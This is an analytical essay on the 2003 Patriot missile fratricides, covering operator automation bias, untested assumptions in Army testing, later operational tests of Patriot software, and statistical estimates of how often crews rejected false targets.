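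The Army made this task harder. It did not tell operators plainly that the computer misclassified tracks, and its board of inquiry found a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among Patriot's developers and users, as Hawley recounts in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Drill-based training and inexperienced crews added to the problem. The team argued that by the start of the war, operators were prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. An operator with this bias monitors the system less carefully and tends to accept its recommendations.

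This chain of causes is plausible, but Hawley presents it as a broad conceptual explanation, and the team did not estimate how much each cause contributed. Most of the causes were also common to the whole Patriot force, so they can explain why crews in general were likely to accept a false target, but not why some fired while others held back, as Alpha Battery's officers reportedly did.

### The assumption nobody tested

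The number of wrong launches depends on how many false nominations the computer produces and how many of them the crew stops. If *m* is the number of false nominations and *r* is the rejection rate, then

wrong launches = *m*(1 − *r*).

Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, the Army expected operators to compensate for these errors, but "this assumption was never verified empirically during testing".

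Without a value for *r*, nobody could say how serious the classification errors were or compare remedies. If crews rejected 80% of the computer's errors, halving those errors would prevent as many wrong launches as raising the rejection rate to 90%. The Army could not tell whether better software or better training would help more unless it knew its crews' actual rejection rate.

The assumption had some basis. Hawley and colleagues write that operators can make up for design flaws in simpler systems, but that this is harder in an automated one. Patriot was at first only one step more advanced than its predecessor, the Hawk, and the Army added automation gradually over 25 years. Perhaps no single upgrade looked large enough to call the assumption into question.

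The evidence that nobody tested the assumption is fairly good but incomplete. It comes from the team's review of the available MANPRINT assessments and test reports, going back to the mid-1980s. Hawley conceded that someone might have noticed the problems of supervision and training, since the team could be certain only that those documents did not discuss them. The review could also have missed a contractor's study or a classified trial. But a result showing that crews reliably caught misclassified tracks would have helped the Army defend itself after the shootdowns, and there is no public sign of one.

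Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 had also occurred in operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War. He cited anecdotal reports of near misses during that war, which he attributed to classification and identification errors in automatic mode. The Army therefore had some warning that crews might fail to stop a wrong engagement, though it had never measured how often this happened.

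### How the gap went unnoticed

In 2006, the Army's manager for Patriot and similar systems asked the team how human-factors specialists had missed these problems in more than 20 years of work on Patriot. The team went back through the old assessments to find out.

It found that evaluators had mostly collected opinions, typically from "user juries", panels of recognised experts who answered the questionnaires and interview questions. Evaluators could not tell from these opinions whether an operator would spot a false missile. Hawley says that operators who are unfamiliar with a system's new functions often "don't know what they don't know".

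Better ways to measure operators' performance already existed. Hawley and two colleagues had proposed an approach to assessing Patriot operators in 1982, and other researchers had put it into practice by 1990. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) described a simulator then under development that would run on an ordinary personal computer, record how operators performed, and score them using that approach.

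The Army's system for classifying test findings also made crew errors look less important. Testers classified soldiers' performance under "supportability", a category for what a weapon needs to keep working in service, rather than as part of the weapon's own performance. A crew's firing at a false track therefore counted as a support problem, and the weapon could still pass. Hawley based this criticism on the 2006 test that the laboratory observed "and other tests", without saying which of the others took place before the war. The criticism is thus weaker evidence about pre-war practice than the findings on questionnaires, which came from the old assessments themselves.

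Evaluators often had a plausible reason for labeling human errors as training issues. In 1990, Hawley and a colleague reviewed a sample of operational tests and found that poor preparation of the participating soldiers was one of the most common reasons tests failed.

Army rules help explain why most of the errors that evaluators attributed to training never got fixed. If a test exposes a fault in the equipment, the programme manager has to produce a "get well" plan before the system can be released, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. Training belongs to other commands, so when an evaluator described a missed false track as a training problem, that process and its deadlines no longer applied. After the 2006 test, the evaluator decided that it had no authority to demand a plan from those commands. It could tell them about the problem, but they did not have to reply.

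MANPRINT had a similar weakness. The programme divided its work into separate fields, including equipment design, staffing, training and safety, and had no effective way to combine them. The danger to friendly aircraft came from a combination of factors. More automation changed the operators' job and therefore the training they needed. Each specialist could do competent work without noticing this connection, and Hawley thinks that is roughly what happened.

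Warnings also came from outside the Army. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes, which had a highly automated air-defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy concluded after more than ten years of research that it needed to train operators as teams and to train them to make decisions in ambiguous situations. Human-factors researchers wrote at length about the Vincennes and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, but Hawley found no mention of either in Patriot's MANPRINT documents.

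Hawley assigns responsibility to the contractor, the Army's developers and its testers, but the review is mainly a criticism of Hawley's own profession, human factors. That makes it more credible than if it had blamed only the engineers.

### What experiments showed about overtrust

The laboratory's explanation depends on the idea that people check automated recommendations less carefully than they should. The team took its evidence for this from other researchers' experiments.

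Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied decision-making in a simulated military command-and-control task with imperfect automation. As Hawley and colleagues summarise the results, participants relied too heavily on the automation when it gave them choices of decision or action, and checked the underlying information less carefully than when it did not. Patriot's "to-be-engaged queue" is much like that automation because it gives the operator a ranked list of targets, not just a picture of the sky.

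The same researchers pointed out an irony of automation: the more reliable a system is, the more harm it does when it fails, because repeated success makes people complacent. This means that *m* and *r* may not be independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer produces 100 false nominations and the crew rejects 90% of them, which leaves 10 wrong launches. If an upgrade halves the false nominations to 50 but the crew becomes more trusting and rejects only 70%, there will be 15 wrong launches. Without testing the software and crew together, the Army therefore could not safely assume that better software would reduce fratricide.

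Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder reported in 2005 that people can manage imperfect automation if they know in advance what kind of errors it makes and why. They also warned that automation less than 75% reliable could be worse than none. Whether Patriot met that threshold depends on how reliability is measured. Its computer classified far more than 75% of friendly aircraft correctly. But an operator who sees a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols represent real missiles. Iraq fired at least 23 missiles, and Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks. If 200 of those were false missiles, and every real missile also appeared on a screen, only about one missile symbol in ten would have represented a real missile.

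Crews in Kuwait had only part of the advance knowledge that Wickens and colleagues recommend. They knew that false tracks were common but not how to recognise one. Hawley and colleagues wanted the Army to test the automation extensively, pushing it to its limits to find out where it failed, and teach crews to be suspicious in those situations. They doubted this would be easy, and wrote that even well-prepared operators might be unable to adjust their trust so precisely.

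Hawley and colleagues found that an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience to qualify as a Patriot tactical control officer, while a US Army officer needed about eight. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months to qualify for their job. The US officers' shorter preparation makes it less likely that American crews knew enough to compensate for the computer's errors, but it does not show that Israeli crews rejected more false targets.

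The Army acted more readily on the controls than on the training. To replace the awkward practice of keeping launchers on standby, it added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. The laboratory demonstrated a more intensive form of training with an operational Patriot unit, with good results. Units can now buy the equipment, but Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that there had been little follow-up on the change in teaching methods, which the team considered the most important part.

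### A warning from 1992

Hawley was not a neutral investigator. In 1992, while working on an automation project for the air-defence community at Fort Bliss, Hawley had urged system and training developers to be cautious about Patriot's automatic mode. When this had no effect, Hawley put the argument in an unpublished paper, "The Human Side of Automation", an early version of the laboratory's 2005 report. The core of the explanation was therefore 12 years older than the investigation. In the 2017 essay, Hawley calls the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen" and recalls not being surprised by them.

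A prediction is better evidence than an explanation made afterwards. Hawley recalls that one of the lead technical specialists on the Army's own inquiry read the 1992 paper and told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. But this is Hawley's own account of praise for the paper, and outsiders cannot easily check how specific the prediction was because the paper was unpublished. Hawley had also expected an accident for 12 years, which may have made him quick to recognise the cause he expected.

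The 1994 report is the closest published record of Hawley's early concerns. It names Patriot as an example of a weapon whose operators now monitored a computer, and it warns that the drawbacks of "clumsy" automation often become clearest at critical moments. Hawley grouped the dangers under two headings: operators losing track of the situation and losing their skills. Neither is quite the same as an operator believing a false label, so the report supports the claim that Hawley foresaw trouble, but not that anyone had publicly predicted this particular kind of mistake.

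The laboratory's team also risked hindsight bias, which Hawley accused the Army's board of showing when it recommended a reprimand. The team wrote that it had tried to avoid this bias. Test reports on any complicated weapon probably describe human errors that nobody fixed. Errors that came before an accident later look like warnings, and people forget the rest. A fair test of the theory would compare Patriot with other automated weapons that had similar test results and no accidents, but the team studied only Patriot. Hawley acknowledges that human-factors specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very weak at predicting when or how often.

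Despite these limits, other evidence makes the explanation more convincing. The Defense Science Board's task force, which finished its work before the laboratory briefed Vane, made similar criticisms of the automation and the training. The two groups were not fully independent, however, because both drew on the Army's investigations. Similar errors occurred again in the 2006 test.

### Ding's rival explanation

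In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that the decisive mistakes were made long before combat and outside the Patriot units. He argues that military software becomes dangerous when developers hear too little from the people who will use it. The Pentagon has traditionally bought software through a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

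According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways. Developers produce confusing displays and controls, fail to discover how soldiers will use the system, and leave known faults in place because it is too late to fix them. Patriot provides an example of each. Hawley described an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it, which the Army fielded anyway because it had already spent the money. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because the Patriot's computer had been running so long that a timing error had built up. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. Ding argues that the known fault in 2003 was Patriot's trouble identifying friendly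 aircraft.

Ding's account agrees with the laboratory's on many points, but the agreement is weak confirmation because much of Ding's evidence on Patriot comes from Hawley's publications and recollections. Hawley had also criticised the waterfall process. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements by including the F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, although Patriot launched no missile in that case.

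The two accounts differ about testing. Ding writes that nobody tested whether operators could meet the demands on them until the end of development, when it was too late to change the design, which implies that a test eventually took place. Hawley wrote that testing never verified the assumption that operators could compensate for classification errors. Hawley's version is probably more reliable, because the laboratory's team had read the test reports.

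Ding's theory explains the Tornado shootdown well. Training could have taught crews to doubt the labels that Patriot's broad missile criteria produced, but it could not have narrowed the criteria. The theory explains the failures of encrypted IFF less well, because the Army already knew about them from exercises and more feedback from users would have added little.

Ding concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown better fits a theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are "normal" in complex, fast-moving systems because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee. Ding thinks the false tracks created by neighbouring radars were such an interaction. But they were foreseeable by April 2003, even if they may not have been when engineers designed the radar, because crews had spent weeks watching false missiles appear on their screens.

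Ding recommends bringing users into development earlier, when their comments can still change the design. This would probably have improved the control panel, because soldiers notice when a switch is too sensitive. But it would not necessarily have exposed the crews' overtrust. Patriot soldiers believed that the computer would not confuse aircraft with missiles, so they had no reason to complain about the computer. To discover the problem, developers would have had to show the soldiers false tracks and count how many they stopped.

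## How crews performed in operational tests after 2003

In August 2006, the Army began a limited user test of new Patriot software called PDB-6 (Post-Deployment Build 6). Developers had written PDB-6 partly to correct faults found in Iraq, including several that people in the air-defence community blamed for the shootdowns, so the test would give an early sign of whether the Army had solved the problem. Members of Hawley's team evaluated the soldiers' performance during the test.

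The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, covered the test in two annual reports, both titled *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. In August and September, a simulator at Fort Bliss fed artificial targets to real Patriot equipment. Then, in Colorado, the Army tested Patriot's links with other systems. In November, a unit ran Patriot in the field for an extended period. In three live firings, Patriot intercepted two ballistic missiles and a cruise missile.

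### The fire coordination centre

The test also covered a change in who decides to fire. The Army had added a "fire coordination centre" to the battalion's command post. Hawley compares this new centre to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. If the idea worked, it would take over as "trigger-puller" from the battery control station and the battalion centre, the combination that had failed near Karbala. Hawley thought the Army was implicitly conceding that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle.

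This addressed one weakness of 2003, the isolation of the crew that shot down the Tornado. People in a command post would see more of the airspace and could question a missile label that looked wrong. But they would have to show that seeing more made their decisions more accurate, and that they could decide in the few seconds a missile threat might allow.

The Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner, was an Aegis cruiser with a combat information centre of this kind, so the naval model did not guarantee good decisions.

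### An unprepared unit

Hawley's team grew alarmed as it watched the test unit train from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required level of performance. Trainers concentrated on getting through the events, spent too little time on the air battle, set low standards and gave crews poor feedback. The laboratory had criticised the same habits in its 2006 report on training.

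Hawley writes that simulated fratricides were "still all-too-frequent" in the test itself, as were the conditions that can cause them, such as lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched incorrectly. If the software matches tracks from two radars incorrectly, it may attach one aircraft's identity to another, and the operator may then see a friendly jet marked as hostile.

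The test is good evidence that Patriot and its crews were still dangerous to friendly aircraft, but readers can't calculate from the published account how often crews rejected false nominations. Hawley gives neither the number of simulated fratricides nor the number of false nominations that crews stopped, and some of the wrong engagements may have started with network faults that no operator could have noticed.

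Hawley's team also had a stake in the result, because it had predicted trouble. Other evaluators agreed with it about the crews' preparation. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. DOT&E's fiscal 2007 report reached the same conclusion about some Patriot operations and added that PDB-6 had increased some operators' workload. Hawley is the only public source for the fratricides. DOT&E reported "mixed performance" against aircraft and cruise missiles and did not mention friendly fire.

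### A hollow test

Poor preparation made it hard to tell the crews' failings from the system's. The fire coordination centre might have worked well with capable people in it. Hawley does not report whether the centre improved decisions, although that was one of the main questions the test needed to answer.

In 2000 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) used the term "hollow test" for this problem. As Hawley explains it, such a test meets the requirement to hold a test but adds nothing to what people know about the system. Developers cannot use the results to find faults or judge what the weapon could do with a capable crew.

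Planners who expect a hollow test often restrict the events or script them more tightly so that the crews can cope. Hawley saw "a great deal" of this rescripting in 2006. Rescripting keeps a test on schedule, but it can make the crews look better than they are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test contains ten simple engagements and ten ambiguous ones, and that a crew handles 90% of the simple ones and 30% of the ambiguous ones correctly, for an overall score of 60%. If the planners cut eight of the ambiguous engagements, the crew's expected score rises to 80% even though the crew hasn't improved. Hawley does not say which events the planners changed in 2006, so the effect on the results is unknown. But ambiguous engagements are the most likely to overwhelm a weak crew, and they are also the ones that resemble the shootdowns.

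### Why training went unfixed

After the test, the human-performance evaluators came under what Hawley calls "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of PDB-6, which would put the software into service with a promise to fix it later. The release request mostly did not address the problems with operators and training, even though the evaluators had made a strong case that those problems were serious.

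The independent evaluator could insist on a plan for repairing equipment, but not on one for changing training. The Training and Doctrine Command decided on changes to courses at the air-defence school, and major commands such as Forces Command decided on changes to training in the units. Hawley believed only the Army's operations staff in Washington could order these commands to produce a plan.

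The arrangement is understandable because a release decision concerns a piece of equipment, and the person requesting the release controls that equipment's budget and contractor but not the Army's schools. As a result, a software fault could delay PDB-6, but a crew's inability to use the software safely might not.

### Two simulators for PDB-6.5

The Army put three more versions of the software through operational tests over the next decade. DOT&E's published conclusions about the operators changed very little:

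| Software | Operational test | DOT&E's public finding on operators |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | August 2006 to February 2007 | Some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard |
| PDB-6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | The system's complexity exceeded operators' capabilities and training |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training was inadequate for complex engagements |
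| PDB-8 | October 2016 to November 2017 | Training was still inadequate for complex engagements |

In developmental trials of PDB-6.5 in late 2008, before its operational test, Patriot misclassified some targets, engaged some it should have left alone, and failed to engage some real threats, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2009 report. DOT&E does not say whether any of the wrongly engaged targets represented friendly aircraft, or whether an operator could have stopped the shots. Developmental trials are meant to find faults, so a few errors are not surprising, but these show that the computer still sometimes misclassified targets five years after the war.

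Before the test, the Army also tried to check its operating procedures in an experiment at Fort Bliss in May 2009. Of 102 critical tasks, it confirmed 19 as written, made minor changes to 19, rewrote 46 and could not test 18 because it had cut the exercise short to save time and money. DOT&E later reported that the engagement procedures used in the operational test had made Patriot perform worse against some threats. A crew that followed them exactly might therefore have got a worse result than the equipment allowed.

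DOT&E reported that the operational test was the first for which the Army had two synchronised simulators, so it could feed targets to two batteries at once and show their battalion the combined picture. The testers could therefore have recreated a shared mistake like the one near Karbala, but DOT&E does not say whether they tried.

DOT&E concluded that the system had become too complex for its operators, and for the first time it formally recommended better Patriot training. The Army then corrected the software and ran a follow-up test of the version it would send to its units. According to DOT&E's fiscal 2011 report, the follow-up test did not use representative soldiers as operators. It could show that a software fault was fixed, but it was poor evidence of how ordinary crews would use the new version.

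### Simulated battles without IFF

In fiscal 2006, DOT&E also asked the Army to upgrade the simulators to model IFF and electronic countermeasures such as jamming. The Army had still not done so by 2011, so DOT&E repeated the request that year and listed it again in 2012.

The missing IFF mattered especially for friendly fire. A large part of protecting friendly aircraft is deciding what to make of a reply that is late, garbled or absent, and crews cannot practise this on a simulator that cannot reproduce a broken transponder. If the simulator cannot reproduce a working transponder either, the testers have to leave out the identification step or supply the answer another way. Crews could still have practised rejecting false ballistic missiles, since no missile replies to an IFF query.

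By 2013, DOT&E no longer listed the upgrade among its unfinished recommendations, so the Army had apparently made it. That was seven years after the first request and probably too late for most of the PDB-7 test.

Live testing could have filled some of the gap, but it was also incomplete. The Army first tried to test Mode 5, the successor to the encrypted Mode 4, in developmental trials in 2008. The Federal Aviation Administration was concerned about some of the signals the equipment could send, and the Army could not carry out the test. Soon after the war, DOT&E first asked for tests during large joint exercises, and that request was still open in 2017.

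DOT&E wanted a live test against a realistic anti-radiation missile to check the computer models of such missiles. The Army had obtained a suitable target through the Navy by 2006, but lost it to a higher-priority project. The test could also have helped prevent fratricide. The Tornado met the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, and engineers who want to narrow those criteria need to know how a real one appears on radar.

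### PDB-7 and the decision to accept the risk

Before the PDB-7 test began in May 2012, the Army transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. DOT&E called the transfers understandable but wrote that they left the unit with many inexperienced soldiers and large differences in skill. It asked the Army to limit such transfers in future and to use crews with a realistic mix of ability.

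This weakens the PDB-7 test as evidence about crews in combat. If the Army was sending its best operators to the units most likely to fight, those units were probably better than the one tested at White Sands. But the transfers cannot explain the whole result. DOT&E had reached much the same conclusion after the two previous tests, and it wrote that the departures had made an existing problem worse.

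In another mishap during the live firings, crews could hear the test range's radio network during the launches, although the organisers had not intended to tell them when a target took off. DOT&E did not know whether this had influenced the crews. A crew that has just heard a target take off has no reason to doubt the missile symbol that follows, so the firings could not have measured crews' willingness to doubt what they saw on the screen. DOT&E recommended that future tests use unannounced launches within long windows, during which a crew would have to watch the screen without knowing whether anything was coming.

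In 2013 DOT&E confirmed its preliminary finding that training had not prepared operators for complex engagements. The following year, DOT&E reported in *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* that nothing was being done because there was no money to fix the training and management had decided to accept the risk "to the operational test assessment". DOT&E did not name the managers who made the decision.

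The risk the Army accepted, as DOT&E worded it, was that Patriot would get a poor grade in its next test. The wording is limited evidence, because the report is about testing and DOT&E used the same phrase about an unreliable radar. But the Army planned to replace the radar later, and DOT&E mentions no similar plan for the training. In the same report, DOT&E said the purpose of better training was to make sure operators "are prepared to use the system in combat", which matters more than a test result.

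DOT&E warned in 2015 that the problems found with PDB-7, including those in training, could carry over into PDB-8 if uncorrected. It made the same criticism of training in all four of its annual reports from 2012 to 2015. These reports amount to a single finding, because all four were based on the PDB-7 results, with no new operational test between them.

### Five targets out of five

PDB-8 seemed to address the 2003 shootdowns more directly. According to DOT&E, its aims included reducing false tracks and identifying aircraft better, and it improved support for Mode 5 IFF. The Army tested it from October 2016 to November 2017 in a full initial operational test, which was larger than the earlier limited user tests.

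Patriot intercepted all five live targets: three short-range ballistic missiles, one medium-range ballistic missile and one cruise missile. Yet DOT&E found, as it had for the three previous versions, that training did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements.

These results are compatible, because the five firings tested whether Patriot and its crews could hit real missiles, and none of the targets was an aircraft. The Army had planned to fire at a fixed-wing aircraft using countermeasures but postponed this until 2021, and the crew would have been expected to shoot down that target too. DOT&E's requests for unannounced launches and for crews with a representative mix of skill were also still open when the test ended.

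The simulator missions in the spring of 2017 could have included harder decisions, with friendly aircraft and false tracks among the missiles. DOT&E put the detailed results in a classified report in April 2018. In its public summary, it judged PDB-8 comparable to PDB-7 or better in effectiveness, but found "long-standing shortfalls" in training and new problems in how well the equipment suited its operators. DOT&E did not say in the summary whether false tracks had become rarer. The Defense Department used the test data in deciding to field the software and start full-rate production of the newest interceptor.

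DOT&E's public reports do not define "complex engagements", so it is unclear how relevant this is to friendly fire. The term may refer mainly to large attacks with several kinds of missile, where the difficulty is choosing which to shoot first. A crew could struggle with that and still be good at recognising a mislabelled jet. But both tasks require operators to understand what the computer is doing and to step in when necessary, so training that failed to prepare them for one probably failed to prepare them for the other.

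### What changed in practice

The Army changed its controls and rules more than its training, but by 2007 there were early signs of training reform. Hawley wrote that the air-defence branch was about to replace traditional drills with practice that made soldiers think and interpret unclear situations, and to prepare crews better for the tests of PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. The laboratory had held its training demonstration, which Hawley called a "tentative first step", with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, the battalion Riggs had accompanied in Kuwait.

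DOT&E's later findings suggest that the reform did not go far enough, which fits Hawley's later complaint about the lack of follow-up. Training may still have improved. Each version of the software required more of its operators, so training that improved at the same rate would have remained equally inadequate.

Batteries became less isolated. In the interoperability part of the 2006 test, DOT&E found that Patriot worked markedly better with other air-defence systems than it had in the previous demonstration in 2002, although some problems remained. Working links give a battery a better chance of learning that a friendly jet has been misidentified as a missile.

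The clearest change concerns the automatic mode, which the Army no longer uses because of past fratricides, according to an August 2026 Congressional Research Service report. The mode remains in the system. The report's statement comes from a description of Patriot based on material from an advocacy group and Janes, a defence-intelligence company, rather than on an Army order, and it gives no date for the change. The change is consistent with other measures since 2003, such as the Weapon Safe setting.

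Hawley believes a missed or misunderstood order was enough to launch a missile near Karbala. That is much less likely now that crews don't use the automatic mode, but a crew that believes a false label can still approve the shot. The Army now relies on the operator's judgement to prevent that kind of error, and in DOT&E's view its training had repeatedly failed to develop that skill. The Army will need more people with that skill because it plans to add three Patriot battalions to the present 15 between fiscal 2029 and 2031.

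### The integrated battle command system

The Army is also replacing the setup where each battery relies mainly on its own radar. Its new Integrated Battle Command System connects Patriot radars, smaller Sentinel surveillance radars and Patriot launchers in one network. Soldiers direct the battle from engagement operations centres, where they can see what all the radars have detected. In principle, they can check a doubtful track against other radars, which crews in 2003 could not easily do.

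An early test in 2016 showed that more data could also confuse operators. DOT&E reported that for most of one phase, the workstations displayed multiple false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to pick out the targets that mattered. Such clutter can arise when the software fails to recognise that reports from different radars refer to the same aircraft and shows each as a separate track. The workstations also lagged and froze, and repairing one typically took about 13 minutes, far longer than a missile attack would last.

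The operators also could not "effectively coordinate with engagement and identification authorities", according to a DOT&E finding quoted by CSIS, a Washington research organisation. This was similar to the situation in 2003, with false tracks on the screen and no reliable way to ask anyone about them. This time, however, the fault lay in immature software that the Army had not yet fielded, and the Army postponed the system to fix it.

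A test like this would have been a good opportunity to measure a rejection rate. Only one aircraft was in the sky, so the evaluators knew which tracks were false and could have counted how many the operators accepted as real.

The Army held the full initial operational test from August 2021 to October 2022. It included simulated battles, live aircraft and three missile firings. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the evaluators assessed whether soldiers could operate the system and whether their training was adequate, but DOT&E put its conclusions in a classified report. The programme received approval for full-rate production in April 2023, though the conditional release to soldiers covered only a test battalion in the United States.

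Methods for testing Patriot itself had improved by then. In 2006 there had been a single simulator. In 2023 DOT&E described using digital tools to feed scenes of full-scale combat into live Patriot batteries, with their operators at the controls. It is not public whether the scenes included mislabelled friendly aircraft or false missiles, or how the operators responded to them.

The most recent evidence comes from a follow-on test of the new command system that began in June 2025. The U.S. Army announced that on 2 October, soldiers of the 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery tracked two manoeuvring cruise missiles, identified them as hostile and destroyed each with the first interceptor. It called the firing the culmination of the test. Like the 2017 firings, this one included no false target, so it did not show whether the soldiers would hold fire when they should.

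The simulated part of the test, where false targets would be easiest to include, started late because of problems with the simulation tools, and the Army will have to repeat some of the runs, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026. In late 2024, DOT&E also could not judge how a new three-sided Patriot radar performed against ballistic missiles, because the simulation was not valid for that purpose.

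DOT&E also wrote in the 2026 report that surveys are often the only way to assess a system's usability and the workload, fatigue and frustration it causes. That is reasonable for fatigue and frustration, which soldiers know better than observers do, but questionnaires had already failed to reveal that Patriot operators trusted the computer too much. DOT&E expected the repeated simulator runs to finish by the end of March 2026 and planned to publish its assessment of the command system in another classified report.

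## How large the gap was

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion, of which nine destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. General Vane, who asked the Army Research Laboratory for help, considered two in 11, or 18%, an unacceptable rate. This figure is a fair measure of how badly the war went for Patriot, but it is not the crews' error rate.

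### Two engagements out of 11

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate any rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for two fratricides in 11 engagements runs from about 2% to 52%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more fratricides if the underlying rate were at the bottom of that range, and the same chance of seeing two or fewer if it were at the top. The calculation assumes that every engagement carried the same risk, but commanders changed the launch procedure between the two shootdowns.

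A longer war would have narrowed the interval, but the result still would not have been an error rate for crews. When a crew rejects a false nomination, it launches nothing, so the correct decision isn't counted. Engagements of real missiles are counted, although in those cases the crew had no false nomination to reject. The percentage therefore depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. With equally skilled crews and the same two mistakes, it would have been 2% if Patriot had engaged 98 real missiles instead of nine, and 100% if it had engaged none.

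The count of 11 may also be too low. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* quotes logs of the air battle from the third day of the war, about 12 hours before the loss of the Tornado. One battery "auto engaged a spurious track", and the missile launched before the crew could override the system. Space Command, which runs the satellites that detect missile launches, confirmed that the track was spurious. The missile hit nobody, so no count of fratricides includes the launch, but the crew still failed to stop a false nomination.

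If the logs are accurate and the battery was American, three of the 12 engagements by US units were wrong (25%, with a confidence interval of about 5% to 57%). CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* also counts three out of 12, but its third case is the F-16 incident, in which Patriot fired no missiles.

No other public account confirms the log entry, but the official tally may be incomplete. The list of briefings given to the Defense Science Board's task force includes one titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", so somebody had numbered at least 15 volleys. Several may have been aimed at the same Iraqi missile, and some may have come from coalition batteries. The title doesn't rule out a launch at a nonexistent target, but it isn't evidence of one.

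### Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties

The record looks far better when measured against the Defense Science Board's figure of 41,000 coalition sorties. Two shootdowns in that many sorties is a rate of one per 20,500, with an exact 95% interval from roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

This is closer to what a pilot would want to know, although it averages over flights that passed many batteries and flights that passed none. It is no better than the 18% as a measure of crews, because most sorties never gave a crew anything to reject. The risk per sortie combines two things:

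risk per sortie = (false nominations per sortie) × (share that crews fail to stop).

The shootdown rate alone doesn't show how well the crews caught the computer's errors. One shootdown per 20,500 sorties could mean that the computer nominated a friendly aircraft once in 20,500 sorties and the crews stopped none of its errors. It could equally mean that the computer did so once in every 205 sorties and the crews stopped 99% of its errors, saving aircraft almost every day.

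Sorties are also the wrong unit for measuring the rate of false tracks, because a battery can fire at a nonexistent missile even when no aircraft is nearby, as the spurious track on the third day suggests.

### Working back to a rejection rate

To say anything about the crews, one has to start from the false nominations. With *m* false nominations and a rejection rate of *r*, the expected number of wrongful engagements, *w*, is again *m*(1 − *r*). Turning this round gives an estimate of the rejection rate:

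*r* = 1 − *w*/*m*.

The crews made two wrongful engagements. If there were 20 false nominations, they rejected 90% of them, and if there were 200, they rejected 99%. If there were only two, they rejected none. The counts of 20 and 200 are illustrations, not estimates of what happened in Iraq.

Even if *m* were known, the rejection rate would remain quite uncertain. If crews failed to stop two out of 20 false nominations, the 95% interval for the rate would run from 68% to 99%. For two out of 200, it would run from about 96% to 99.9%. These intervals assume that false nominations are independent, but in Iraq they probably came in clusters, since one source of interference or one pair of badly placed radars could cause false nominations on several screens. Clustering would make the uncertainty larger than these intervals show.

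The formula also shows why a high rejection rate might not have been enough. If crews reject 99% of false nominations, a force that faces 200 of them in a war has only about a 13% chance of avoiding a wrongful launch (0.99^200). To average one wrongful launch per ten such wars, crews would have to reject 99.95%. Judging whether a crew is good enough therefore requires knowing how often the computer will be wrong.

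### The missing count of false tracks

The press figure of "hundreds" of false tracks before and during the invasion comes from Riggs. No known official document gives a number.

The Army's "Initial Lessons Learned" briefing, the deleted report that mentioned the false tracks in Jordan, was the most likely place to find a count of false tracks, but the passages that Riggs quotes don't contain one. CBS News quotes an Army report as saying that "various Patriot locations throughout the theater" were identifying "spurious TBMs", or tactical ballistic missiles. This shows that the problem was widespread, but not how often it occurred. The U.S. Army's information paper of September 2003 refers only to "anomalies".

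Later official accounts do not give the number of false tracks. In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced the results of its investigation into Patriot's performance, with figures for sorties, intercepts, fratricides and batteries (41 American and 13 from coalition countries). It did not mention false tracks, although it promised software that would classify and correlate objects better. The Defense Science Board's public summary also omits the number.

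The military could have produced such a figure, because it had published something similar about the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *FALSE ALARMS AND FALSE TARGETS* includes a graph of that war's false missile alarms, which became less frequent after the first eight days, possibly because people judged the warnings better or adjusted their procedures. Most of these alarms came from the wider warning system, and the Pentagon dealt separately with Patriot's own false targets. It acknowledged that Patriot missiles had been fired at false targets in that war too, so the launch of March 2003 would not have been the first of its kind.

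A count of false tracks from 2003 would still not give *m*. Some of the tracks appeared before the invasion, and several batteries may have displayed the same one. CBS News also reported that the computer usually corrected its own mistakes. To find *m*, someone would have to go through each battery's records, pick out the tracks the system presented as targets, and find out why no missile followed. That may be impossible for the battalion that shot down the F/A-18, because its recorders were reportedly broken.

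Riggs's sources told him that false missile tracks were still appearing in training exercises at Fort Bliss after the war, in the months before February 2004. Observers there had another chance to record how crews handled each one, under much less pressure than in Iraq, but no such study is public.

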